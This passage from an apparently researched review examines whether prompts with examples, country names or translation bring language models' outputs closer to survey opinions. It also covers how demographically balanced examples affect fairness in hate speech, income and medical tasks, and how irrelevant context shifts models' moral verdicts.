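| South Korea | 0.866 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.896 |
| Vietnam | 0.811 | 0.834 | 0.845 | 0.871 |
| Brazil | 0.883 | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Argentina | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.908 |
| Chile | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.923 | 0.921 |
| Average | 0.869 | 0.892 | 0.894 | 0.904 |

Most of GPT-5's improvement in English came from naming the country, which raised the average score by 0.023. Adding the real percentages raised it by only another 0.002. For China, the name raised the score from 0.835 to 0.895, and the percentages then raised it to 0.900. For Germany, the percentages lowered the score from 0.913 to 0.898.

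Even the small gain for China is uncertain, because Liu and colleagues do not say whether the 144 scored questions include the five examples. If they do, copying the five given answers would by itself raise China's score by about 0.0036, which is most of the 0.0043 gain.

The drop for Germany may have more to do with the examples than with the country. South Korea is the only other country in the table where the percentages lowered GPT-5's score, and only these two countries' prompts used this set of five questions. But adding the percentages for these questions to a prompt that already named the country raised the score from 0.913 to 0.922 in German and from 0.884 to 0.896 in Korean. With only one set of examples per country, it is hard to tell a general effect from an unlucky choice of examples.

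The fixed sets may also explain why the gains were small. The model saw the same five examples for every new question, whereas Meister and colleagues looked for similar questions where they could. One example in the English prompts is about how much people trust those they know personally, and the answers to it probably reveal little about a country's views on religion or democracy.

Some of the other models gained more from the percentages. For DeepSeek-V3, naming China raised the score from 0.795 to 0.828, and adding the percentages raised it to 0.878. GPT-5 scored above 0.878 with the name alone. The examples may have given DeepSeek-V3 information about Chinese opinion that GPT-5 could already draw on when given the country's name. Averaged over all eight models and the same eight countries, the name added 0.014 and the percentages added 0.011.

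### The language of the prompt

Translating the prompt helped GPT-5 more than adding the real percentages did. With the percentages already in the prompt, switching from English to the local language raised GPT-5's average score by 0.010 and the average across all eight models by 0.014. Translation without the country's name or data raised the eight-model average by about 0.017 over the unsteered English prompt.

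A translation may direct the model toward text by people who speak the language, much as a country's name does, although it contains no new data about the country's opinions. Or it may remove a mismatch in wording, because Germans answered the German questionnaire and some questions may have slightly different connotations in English.

A prompt's language is a less precise cue when several countries share it. Switching to Spanish lowered GPT-5's scores for Argentina and Chile when the prompt already contained their percentages. Liu and colleagues suggest that Spanish may lead models to express the average opinion of all Spanish-speaking countries. Subgroups within a country pose the same problem, since urban and rural voters usually speak the same language.

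Liu and colleagues contrast their result with that of an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude, in which translating questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak those languages. That study used the model's log-probabilities, which measure how likely it is to output each answer option next, instead of percentages the model wrote out. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

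### Estimating opinions and giving answers

*Speak vs. Know*, published by the same three researchers in 2026, compares the two distributions. For each country in the World Values Survey, three open models estimated the percentage of people who chose each answer and also answered the questions as a typical respondent. On 37% of the questions, the answer to which a model assigned the highest percentage was not the one it was most likely to choose as a respondent. For example, a model could estimate that most people in a country consider politics "rather important" but answer "very important" when responding as one of them.

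The distributions also differ in how widely they spread the answers. The researchers measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 when every answer falls on one option and 1 when all options are equally common. Real national answers averaged 0.77. The percentages the models wrote when no country was named were somewhat too even (0.83 to 0.87), while their log-probabilities were far too concentrated (0.17 to 0.51).

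This difference in spread explains most of the alignment advantage of written percentages. With the country named, they scored 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for log-probabilities. But when the researchers scored only how close the most likely answer came to the country's most common one, the two methods did about equally well. Meister and colleagues had already found a similar contrast in GPT-4. On their measure, its written percentages had an error of 0.23 and its log-probabilities an error of 0.55. The log-probabilities did worse than giving every option the same probability, which had an error of 0.36.

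All the scores in the GPT-5 table come from written percentages. They show that a prompt can improve a model's estimate of Chinese or German opinion. But the model's answer to a user's moral question depends on its log-probabilities, which the same prompt may not change in the same way.

The researchers propose a compromise that mixes the two distributions:

mixed distribution = w × log-probabilities + (1 − w) × written percentages

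They choose w so that the model's most likely answer usually still ranks first, while the spread stays close to that of the written percentages. Across six models and three sets of questions, the mixture had the same top answer as the log-probabilities in 95.6% of cases, compared with 71.6% for the written percentages. The average error rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. The mixture describes the model more faithfully but does not change the answers users receive.

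### High scores from even answers

A high alignment score can also arise without any knowledge of the country. In Liu and colleagues' first study, DeepSeek-R1 matched Mongolian opinion surprisingly well, although models see little text in Mongolian. The researchers suggested that the model might have picked up indirect signals from regional media or texts in related languages. *Speak vs. Know* gives a simpler explanation. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so a model that hedges on every question will match them well.

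Suppose a model has no information about how a country answered a question, so it gives each of the four options 25%. It scores 0.93 if the country's real percentages are 30, 30, 20 and 20, but 0.59 if they are 80, 15, 4 and 1.

The next table compares the unsteered score of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, with the score of an even answer. The last column shows how much of the distance between the even answer and a perfect match the model covered.

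| Country | Even answer | OLMo | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | 0.863 | 0.888 | 18% |
| United States | 0.800 | 0.892 | 46% |
| Myanmar | 0.750 | 0.767 | 7% |

The raw scores for Mongolia and the United States are almost the same, and Mongolia ranked second among the 66 countries and regions in the survey. Relative to an even split across the answer options, the model did much better for the United States than for Mongolia. With the mixed distribution instead of written percentages, Mongolia fell to tenth place for OLMo and by an average of 11 places across six models.

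*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) had already cast doubt on alignment scores by showing that models' answers can be close to evenly split. The paper tested 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey and found a strong preference for whichever option was labeled A. In its illustration, a model answers whether a person has given birth in the past year. The model gives option A a probability of 82% when A means "Yes" and 80% when A means "No". Averaging the two orders gives about 52% for "Yes", although most people in the census answer "No".

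After this averaging, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but they were still closer to uniform than to the census. Even the version of GPT-4 that came closest to the census gave answers nearer to the real ones than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. On opinion polls, including the World Values Survey, models scored highest for the groups whose answers were most evenly spread.

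This can be true even though the log-probabilities in *Speak vs. Know* are concentrated. If a model strongly prefers the letter A, whichever answer it labels, its probabilities will be very concentrated for any one order of the options but nearly even when averaged over all orders. Some of the concentrated answers may therefore reflect a preference for a letter rather than an opinion.

Liu and colleagues did shuffle the answer options for their written percentages. The countries' scores before and after shuffling had a correlation of at least 0.966 for every model. This suggests that the ranking of countries doesn't depend much on the order of the options, but it doesn't rule out the problem with Mongolia, because a model that gives fairly even answers in any order will keep ranking countries with even answers near the top.

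The same problem could affect steering. If the examples in a prompt have widely spread percentages, the model may spread its own answers more, which would raise its score for a divided country whatever the examples were about. A researcher could check for this by pairing one country's name with another country's percentages in the prompt. If Brazil's percentages raised the score for China as much as China's own did, the gain would have little to do with Chinese opinion.

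### Where examples changed the answers most

*Speak vs. Know* also shows whether examples affect the answers a model is likely to give. Its appendix reports log-probability results that give the alignment score for prompts that only name a group and for prompts that add five examples. These results are averages over six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Questions | Group named | Named, with examples |
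|---|---|---|
| Values and world affairs, by country | 0.805 | 0.816 |
| American politics and society, by party, sex and race | 0.800 | 0.791 |
| Interest in books, by party and sex | 0.661 | 0.727 |

Examples slightly improved all six models' answers to the country questions. On American issues, they worsened five of the six models' answers, even though the examples were the most similar questions available. Gains were larger for books, where every model improved by at least 0.047.

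One explanation is that models learn a great deal about partisan opinion from their training text, but much less about which novels Republicans would like to read. Five more percentages therefore add little information about partisan opinion but a lot about reading preferences. GPT-5's gain from China's percentages was small compared with DeepSeek-V3's, which fits this explanation. On this view, examples shift answers most when they contain information that the model does not already associate with the group's name.

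The gain for books may also come from a simpler correction to the model's general enthusiasm, which wouldn't require learning how one group differs from another. Five sets of real percentages make clear that most people are unlikely to read any particular book. The human baseline could similarly replace a model's general preference for options such as "very important". Swapping the percentages of Democrats and Republicans would help to separate this correction from learning about group differences.

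Examples also seem to have moved the written percentages and the likely answers by different amounts. The study scores the written percentages by how often they agree with the model's likeliest answer, minus their error. On the book questions, the average score fell from 0.50 to 0.41 when the prompt included examples. The two kinds of output must have agreed less often, unless the examples made the written percentages less accurate.

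The weak results on American issues matter more than the strong ones on books for a researcher who wants to correct moral and political answers. The groups often disagree on those issues, and naming the group produced most of the improvement that a prompt could achieve. A reweighted sample, however, often has no familiar name. No short label describes a population that is half urban and half rural, with a particular mix of ages and education levels, so the examples would have to convey its opinions by themselves. Liu and colleagues did not test the closest equivalent, a prompt with a country's real percentages but no country name.

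Survey answers may also be a poor guide to judgments about particular cases. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about their general values and how they would respond to specific situations, such as those involving family. These general values only weakly predicted which values people put first in a given situation, and their priorities could reverse from one topic to another. A model could match a country's answers on the importance of family almost perfectly and still misjudge what people there would advise a daughter who wants to take a job abroad.

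## Demographically balanced examples in hate speech detection

National survey percentages already combine the answers of a whole country. When the examples are individual cases, the researcher has to combine the groups inside the prompt, and the most literal way is to include equal numbers from each. Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, tried this with 12 models of the time on three tasks:

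- **Hate speech.** The model decides whether a social media post contains offensive language. The posts come from a collection called HateXplain, and the groups are the races that the posts target.
- **Tweet sentiment.** The model decides whether a tweet is happy or sad. The groups are two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English, which stand in for race.
- **Biographies.** The model picks a person's occupation from a list of eight. The groups are men and women.

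Whether a post is offensive is a value judgment. Survey strata divide the people who answer, but the groups here divide the texts by whom they are about or, for the tweets, by dialect. A balanced prompt therefore covers each group's texts equally but doesn't balance the opinions of the annotators who judged them. For hate speech, the researchers kept only the majority label and dropped posts without one, which removed much of the disagreement that a survey would measure.

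### Five ways to choose ten examples

Aguirre and colleagues compared prompts without examples to prompts with ten examples, which they chose in five ways:

- **Random:** ten examples from the whole pool.
- **Similar:** the ten examples closest in meaning to the test item.
- **Diverse:** one typical example from each of ten clusters of texts.
- **Same group:** random examples from the test item's own group.
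- **Balanced:** equal numbers from each group, such as five biographies of women and five of men. The same set serves for every test item.

Their fairness score depends on recall, the share of items with a given label that the model labels correctly. The score is

fairness = 1 − max (recallᵢ − recallⱼ)

where i and j are any two groups. If a model recognises 90% of the offensive posts about one race and 70% of those about another, and the other races fall in between, its score is 0.80, or 80 on the percentage scale used below.

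The score measures equal treatment, so it can be high even when a model treats all groups equally badly. With same-group examples, the model UL2 scored a perfect 100 on hate speech, but its F1, which combines precision and recall, was only 44.4, slightly below the 45.2 of random guessing.

The next table gives averages over all 12 models, including those that did no better than guessing.

| Examples | Hate speech: F1 | Fairness | Tweets: F1 | Fairness | Biographies: F1 | Fairness |
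|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 86.6 | 39.6 | 96.6 | 38.8 | 94.8 |
| Random | 49.6 | 78.9 | 42.9 | 97.1 | 66.0 | 88.2 |
| Similar | 52.1 | 77.5 | 50.9 | 97.7 | 62.3 | 90.8 |
| Diverse | 46.3 | 77.3 | 43.9 | 96.7 | 66.1 | 88.4 |
| Same group | 49.2 | 80.0 | 43.2 | 94.6 | 65.8 | 89.2 |
| Balanced | 50.6 | 82.2 | 43.0 | 96.8 | 64.4 | 89.6 |

Adding random examples improved performance in about 70% of settings but worsened fairness in about 60%. Balanced sets were fairer on average than same-group sets in all three tasks, although their F1 was higher only for hate speech. No strategy was best for every model and task. Aguirre and colleagues concluded that similar examples offered the best compromise overall, but on hate speech these examples were almost five points less fair than balanced ones.

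Results for single models varied much more. On hate speech, replacing random examples with balanced ones lowered GPT-3.5's fairness from 80.5 to 78.6 but raised that of Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, from 66.1 to 92.8. Alpaca's F1 was only 48.9, barely above guessing, which makes its fairness gain less impressive. The gain was also measured with only one set of ten posts, and another balanced set might have had a different effect.

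Leaving out the weakest models makes balancing look better. Six models beat guessing on hate speech with both random and balanced examples. Balancing raised their average fairness from 74.0 to 82.0, or from 75.5 to 79.9 without Alpaca. But five of the six also beat guessing with no examples, and four of those five were fairer with no examples than with balanced ones. Balancing thus seems to have undone part of the harm that random examples did, rather than corrected a bias the models already had.

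Similarity to the test item also mattered in ways that group membership didn't capture. About 80% of the examples chosen for similarity came from the test item's own group, yet performance often fell sharply when the researchers chose similar examples only from that group.

Aguirre and colleagues found that prompting tended to be fairer than training a small classifier for the task, but less accurate. On hate speech, the trained classifier had an F1 of 72.7, higher than any prompt achieved, but a fairness score of only 40.0. Adding a penalty for unequal recall during training raised its fairness to 86.9 and its F1 to 73.2. GPT-3.5 with balanced examples had a fairness score of 78.6 and an F1 of 67.8.

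### Varying groups and labels separately

A balanced set can change the mix of labels as well as the mix of groups. Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, varied the two shares separately. In their main task, models predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with women as the minority group. They measured fairness as the share of women predicted to have a high income divided by the share of men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. These are GPT-3.5's results:

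| Examples | Accuracy | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 0.41 |
| Half women, half high earners | 73.1% | 0.65 |
| All women, half high earners | 73.3% | 0.68 |
| All women, all with the same income label | 72.3% | 0.67 |

Most of the improvement came from adding examples of any kind. Going from half women to all women added only 0.03 to the ratio, and changing the label share made almost no difference.

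A further test isolated the effect of the word for gender. The researchers relabelled the men in an all-male prompt as women and changed nothing else, which raised the ratio from 0.51 to 0.59. Relabelling women as men lowered it from 0.71 to 0.59. This is good evidence that the model responds to the stated group and not only to other differences between the men's and women's records, although it comes from a single random draw of examples.

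The choice of women in the prompt mattered more than their number. Eight randomly chosen examples, all women and half of them high earners, gave a ratio of 0.73. Hu and colleagues then searched for a better set by testing many on separate validation data, favouring examples that made the model both accurate and fair. This raised the ratio to 0.89 with the same shares of groups and labels. Ordinary survey weights would not capture this difference because they treat all respondents in a stratum alike.

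### Flipping labels to equalise groups

Another method changes the labels themselves. Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Fairness*, give a model 12 test cases at once and choose the examples as follows:

1. For each test case, find the most similar training example from the same group. The examples then have the same group mix as the test cases.
2. Calculate the share of positive labels in each group of examples.
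3. If the shares differ, take the group with the lower share and find its negative example that least resembles its test case. Change that example's label to positive.
4. Repeat until the shares are equal.

Suppose one of three women and two of three men have positive labels. Changing one woman's label from negative to positive brings both groups to two in three.

The first step resembles matching a sample to a population, but the third is not weighting, because flipping labels changes a group's average answer and weighting does not. In the balanced prompt from the survey example, 70% of the urban answers and 40% of the rural ones are approvals. Equalising the groups would mean turning three rural disapprovals into approvals, which would raise overall approval from 55% to 70% and attribute to three people opinions they had rejected.

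A researcher might defend a flip in hiring or lending, where a past decision may have been unfair. But in a survey, disagreement between groups is part of what the researcher wants to represent, so a rural respondent's disapproval is not an error to correct.

The current version of *Few-Shot Fairness* tests GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small on income, reoffending and law school admissions. Its fairness score is the share of batches in which the two groups' positive rates differed by no more than 20 percentage points. When the prompt did not mention fairness, adding the examples changed this score very little, from 0.61 to 0.60 for income and from 0.46 to 0.49 for each of the other two tasks. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of matching groups from the effect of flipping labels.

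Asking for fairness had a larger effect. When the prompt told the model to give both groups the same chance of a positive result, the average score was 0.57 without examples and 0.64 with them. But such instructions lowered accuracy by about ten points. That loss was avoidable in principle. Each batch held three people from every combination of group and correct label, so a model that labelled everyone correctly would also have given the two groups equal positive rates.

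Hu and colleagues' results also count against flipping. When they gave all the examples in a prompt the same income label, whether high or low, the ratio between women's and men's rates fell every time. For the prompt with only women, it fell from 0.71 to 0.65 with one label and 0.51 with the other.

### A balanced prompt can still link a group to a label

Equal numbers of each group and equal numbers of each label don't guarantee that the two are unrelated. Each of these hypothetical prompts has eight posts, with four about group A, four about group B, and four labelled offensive:

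| Prompt | A, offensive | A, harmless | B, offensive | B, harmless | Difference in offensive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 points |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 50 points |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 100 points |

All three prompts have balanced group totals and balanced label totals, but in the third, the group alone is enough to predict the label. Raking can leave the same kind of imbalance in a survey because it matches the totals for each variable, not the combinations of variables.

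Such links arise easily by chance. In the tweet data that Aguirre and colleagues used, exactly half of each dialect's tweets were happy. If a researcher randomly draws five tweets from each dialect, the two sets have the same number of happy tweets only about 25% of the time, and the numbers differ by two or more about 34% of the time. This may be one reason balanced sets had such erratic effects.

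*BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models pick up these links. It gave three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) medical images with diagnoses as examples. The two tasks were recognising malignant skin lesions in patients with light or dark skin and recognising a collapsed lung in chest X-rays of men and women.

Raising the overall share of positive examples made positive predictions more frequent, which is consistent with majority label bias. The researchers then kept the number of examples constant and widened the difference in positive share between the groups. Most models reproduced part of this difference in their predictions. The gap in predictions reached about 30 percentage points for skin lesions and about 10 for chest X-rays.

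Xu and colleagues suggest that the gap depends on how well a model can recognise the groups. The models identified skin tone from photographs very accurately, but were much worse at identifying a patient's sex from an X-ray. Likewise, a model might be less able to link opinions to groups if the survey answers in its prompt don't say who gave them. Leaving out this information would also make it harder for the model to use real group differences.

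Even examples with no link between group and label could create a bias. Without examples, GPT-4o predicted malignancy about equally often for light and dark skin. Given examples with the same malignancy rate in both groups, it predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often for dark skin, although the rates in the test images were also equal. Gemini started with a gap of about 20 points in the same direction, and the examples narrowed it modestly. Each group had only 52 test images, so 10 points is about five images.

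Adding examples also improved GPT-4o's F1 for patients with dark skin and worsened it for patients with light skin, whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or both equally. This could not happen with a survey estimator, because adding respondents from one stratum improves the estimate for that stratum and does not change the estimates for the others.

Xu and colleagues recommend matching the share of positive labels to the target population, both overall and within each group. For opinions, this means preserving real differences between groups, so the survey prompt should keep its different urban and rural approval rates, even though this links group to answer. Using equal numbers of examples for each combination of group and label, as in the first of the three hypothetical prompts, would suit the skin lesion task but misrepresent both urban and rural opinion.

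Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, tested a method that takes the same number of relevant examples from every combination of group and diagnosis. With eight examples of eye scans, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average gap in accuracy between groups was 5.8 points, compared with 6.1 with random examples and 9.9 with none. The gap between ethnic groups narrowed from 8.5 to 6.4 points, but the gap between races widened from 5.6 to 7.1. These small changes are uncertain because another table in the paper gives different figures for the same comparison.

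Balancing some traits can also leave others badly unbalanced. A version of the method that balanced gender and race perfectly still left an 88-point gap between the largest and smallest ethnic groups' shares of the examples, slightly more than random selection did.

### Tests on newer models

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated Hu and colleagues' mixtures with 16 examples and newer models. The table shows results for the income task with people grouped by race. It compares random examples with balanced ones, in which half the people are from the minority and half have high incomes. The recall gap is the difference between groups in the share of high earners that the model recognises. The prediction gap is the difference in how often it predicts a high income, correctly or not.

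| Model | Accuracy: random → balanced | Recall gap (points) | Prediction gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7% → 79.7% | 18.9 → 10.7 | 14.1 → 17.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2% → 83.1% | 11.7 → 11.1 | 12.5 → 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.3% → 75.7% | 9.6 → 6.7 | 12.2 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 81.9% → 74.5% | 13.9 → 6.9 | 13.0 → 16.3 |

In all four models, balanced examples narrowed one gap, widened the other and lowered accuracy. Whether balancing made the models fairer therefore depends on the measure, and Aguirre and colleagues' score is based only on recall.

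The likely cause is the mix of labels. Most people in the census data are not high earners, so random examples contain mostly low earners, while half of the balanced examples are high earners. A model that follows the prompt will predict high incomes too often, which helps it find more of the high earners but also produces more false positives. A cleaner test would balance the groups and leave the share of high earners as it is in the data.

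Flipped labels reduced accuracy far more. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.4% without examples to 53.6% with flipped labels. Its recall gap was then 10.0 points, barely smaller than the 10.7 points with correctly labelled balanced examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash was much less affected, with an accuracy of 79.0%.

The same study gives a reason to discount earlier successes, which Hu and colleagues and others obtained on test sets with equal numbers of each group and label. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on data with natural proportions instead, the average prediction gap more than doubled. On average, ordinary statistical classifiers with established bias corrections were also fairer and more accurate than prompting.

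Recent models still show large differences between groups in hate speech detection. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on HateXplain with a prompt that contained only a moderation policy. The model labelled 61% of harmless posts about African people as hate speech, but only 14% of harmless posts about women. Measuring recall on hateful posts would not reveal these false alarms.

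Adding a "playbook", a learned guide to making the decisions, reduced false alarms from 41% to 17% of harmless posts and raised the F1 for hate speech from 72.0 to 77.4. The same playbook reduced false alarms from 55% to 26% on another model, GLM-5.2. It did not remove the inequality between groups, since Gemini still flagged 35% of harmless posts about African people and none about women. These percentages come from only 137 harmless posts, but the overall reduction is large. If the fault lies in how a model judges a post, guidance on that judgment addresses it more directly than changing the mix of groups in the examples.

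## Moral verdicts and the text around them

When a model's moral verdict changes after a researcher adds balanced examples, the cause may be the judgments in those examples and the people who made them, or the mere presence of added text. In several experiments from 2026, models changed their moral verdicts in response to text irrelevant to the case, so a shift in the right direction doesn't prove that the examples corrected anything.

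### Irrelevant stories and emotions

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 "moral distractors". Half were short stories and half were images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, that might excuse someone's behaviour. They added the stories to prompts with moral questions and measured how much this changed the answer probabilities of GPT-4.1 and three small open models.

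In dilemmas without a clearly right answer, the average shift ranged from 10 to 21 percentage points. When one action was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B 30 points less likely to choose it. Gemma 3 4B became 48 points more likely to call an everyday action wrong.

The neutral stories help separate the effect of emotion from the effect of extra text. In the clear-cut dilemmas, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the better action by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did. At least 21 points of Llama's 30-point drop would therefore have occurred with a neutral story, such as one about getting ready for work. The unpleasant content did make the difference for Gemma, whose probability of "wrong" was 53 points higher after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones.

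A researcher who compares balanced survey answers only with an empty prompt could mistakenly attribute to the groups an effect that any text of that length would have had. Instructions to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably reduce the effect of those circumstances, and increased it in two of the small models. GPT-4.1 was consistently less sensitive than the small models, so the largest measured effects may not apply to the strongest current models.

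Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added only an emotion to each situation. For example, "I am buying a purebred puppy" began with "Feeling joy" in one version and "Feeling remorse" in another. Seven models rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 7. Across 4,678 contested situations, positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's average rating by 1.21 points and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. For GPT-5.1, positive emotions raised ratings by only 0.12 points and negative ones lowered them by only 0.24.

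A second test used groups of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner is reasonable on an anniversary but not after cheating on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims and counted how often the unreasonable pair then received the higher average rating.

| Model | Reversed by a positive emotion | Reversed by a negative emotion |
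|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 18% | 19% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4% | 3% |

Within each model family, the smaller model made more reversals. Four human annotators showed no such systematic shift. On average, they rated 100 situations at 3.82 without an emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one. But four people are too few to represent human judgment in general. Each annotator also rated all three versions, so they may have noticed that only the emotion differed, whereas the models rated each version separately.

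Even relevant details can affect models and people differently. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added details about consequences, emotions or relationships to difficult dilemmas and tested 22 models. Most models' judgments shifted toward breaking a moral rule, but the details that affected them most were not the ones that affected people most. A model that matched human judgments on the plain dilemma did not necessarily match them once the details changed. Examples that correct the answer to one version of a question may therefore fail on another.

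### Retelling the same dilemma

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a personal conflict. A language model rewrote each post in several ways, and four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was to blame: the narrator, the other party, both or neither. The researchers also varied how they asked for the verdict, using a sample of 100 unaltered posts.

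| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (three identical runs) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as removing a sentence | 7.5% |
| An added cue, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Asking for no verdict and inferring one from the model's advice | 55.0% |

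Small edits had no more effect than running the same prompt again. Retelling the story moved verdicts away from blaming one person and toward blaming both or neither.

The retellings may have changed more verdicts than the small edits partly because they rewrote the whole post, whereas the small edits affected a sentence at most. The change of perspective may not be the main reason, since the original posts were already in the first person and a first-person retelling without the forum's jargon still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for a third-person retelling.

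Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. When the narrator added "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models blamed the narrator slightly more often.

Newer models may be more consistent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. Every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both wordings of at least nine scenarios. But ten pairs are too few to establish a precise rate of agreement, and a paraphrase may change less than a full retelling does.

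In a survey prompt, "I oppose the tax", "This voter opposes the tax" and a question followed by "No" all report the same opinion. If switching between these forms changes the output as much as switching between urban and rural respondents, the effect of the respondents is hard to identify.

### Changing only the verdicts

The most direct test changes only the verdicts in the moral examples and keeps their topic, length and format fixed. There is little evidence of this kind. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two groups to save from death, such as a number of left-handed or right-handed people. Some prompts included three examples in which the smaller group was saved, and that group was always made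 up of the same kind of people. A matching prompt favoured the other kind.

The examples rarely pushed choices in the wrong direction. When the models reasoned before answering, the effect of the examples rose by 223% on the rescue choices and by 251% on questions about social stereotypes. But on the rescue choices, reasoning weakened the influence of emotional appeals, stated user preferences and role-play by an average of 65%.

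In their written reasoning, the models often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task, which may explain this. After examples that favoured right-handed people, for instance, Grok 4.1 Fast looked for a hypothesis under which right-handedness was more valuable.

The verdicts in moral examples can therefore have a large effect on a model's output, but not necessarily because they represent anyone's views. A model that infers a rule from the examples may treat three matching choices as a general policy rather than as a sample of three opinions.

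La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, came closer to asking whose conduct an example describes. They had eight small open models choose for a named person, such as Alex, who receives €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. The prompt first described something good, neutral or bad that the person had done on another occasion. Replacing a bad deed with a good one raised the probability of the most ethical choice by 15.4 points in Gemma 2 9B (95% interval 6.8 to 24.6), but by only 0.1 points in OLMo 2 1B.

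In another test, each prompt described three earlier deeds. Replacing neutral deeds with good ones, one at a time, generally made the ethical choice more likely, while replacing them with bad ones usually had little effect, an asymmetry that a weighted survey does not have.

When the researchers attributed the same deed to someone other than Alex, its effect weakened in four models, which suggests that those models took account of who did it. In three models, however, the other person's deed still shifted Alex's choice. The good and bad deeds came from different real-life descriptions, so topic and wording varied along with the moral content.

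Leaving some verdicts out of the examples can also cause errors. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in judging real-life conflicts fell by 2.7 points when the examples included only cases where the author or the other person was at fault, and none with the verdicts "everybody", "nobody" or "more information needed".

Older studies found that the labels in examples had little influence on models' answers. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced correct labels with random ones, which barely reduced accuracy on a range of tasks. Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, ran a similar test with moral categories such as care, loyalty and authority. They gave models 15 labelled texts with an expert's reasons for each label, then scrambled the labels and reasons. With the correct examples, the larger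 models gave answers that were closer to their answers with the scrambled examples than to the true labels.

*Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (2024) offers a possible explanation. When a dataset combines several annotators' judgments, different annotators can determine the label in different examples, so the labels may look inconsistent and a model may ignore them as noise. The answers in a balanced prompt conflict similarly, whereas Blandfort and colleagues' examples all fitted one simple rule. Models may follow verdicts that form an obvious pattern but rely on their priors when the verdicts conflict, which would make a representative set of examples less influential than a one-sided one.

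### Controls for a claim of correction

Suppose a model gives a policy 70% approval, while 55% of the population approves of it. A researcher adds 20 balanced examples on related issues to the prompt, and the model's figure falls to 58%. Before calling this a correction, the researcher needs to know how much of the 12-point drop depends on the opinions in the examples.

One control uses the same examples with their verdicts shuffled among the questions. This preserves the length, the format and the number of "yes" answers, but breaks the link between each question and its answer. If the model's figure still falls to 61%, a 9-point shift doesn't require real opinions. Haller and colleagues' control for the Swiss questionnaire used random answers, which can also change the number of "yes" answers. The researcher should keep the questions in the same order and average over several shuffles,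 since a single shuffle may leave many questions with their original answers.

A second control replaces the examples with the same number of answers on unrelated topics, such as cooking or travel. These should match the originals in length, tone and share of "yes" answers. If they also lower the figure substantially, much of the shift comes from adding answers of any kind. This comparison is imperfect because people's tastes can hint at their politics, so a model might still draw a legitimate inference from the unrelated answers.

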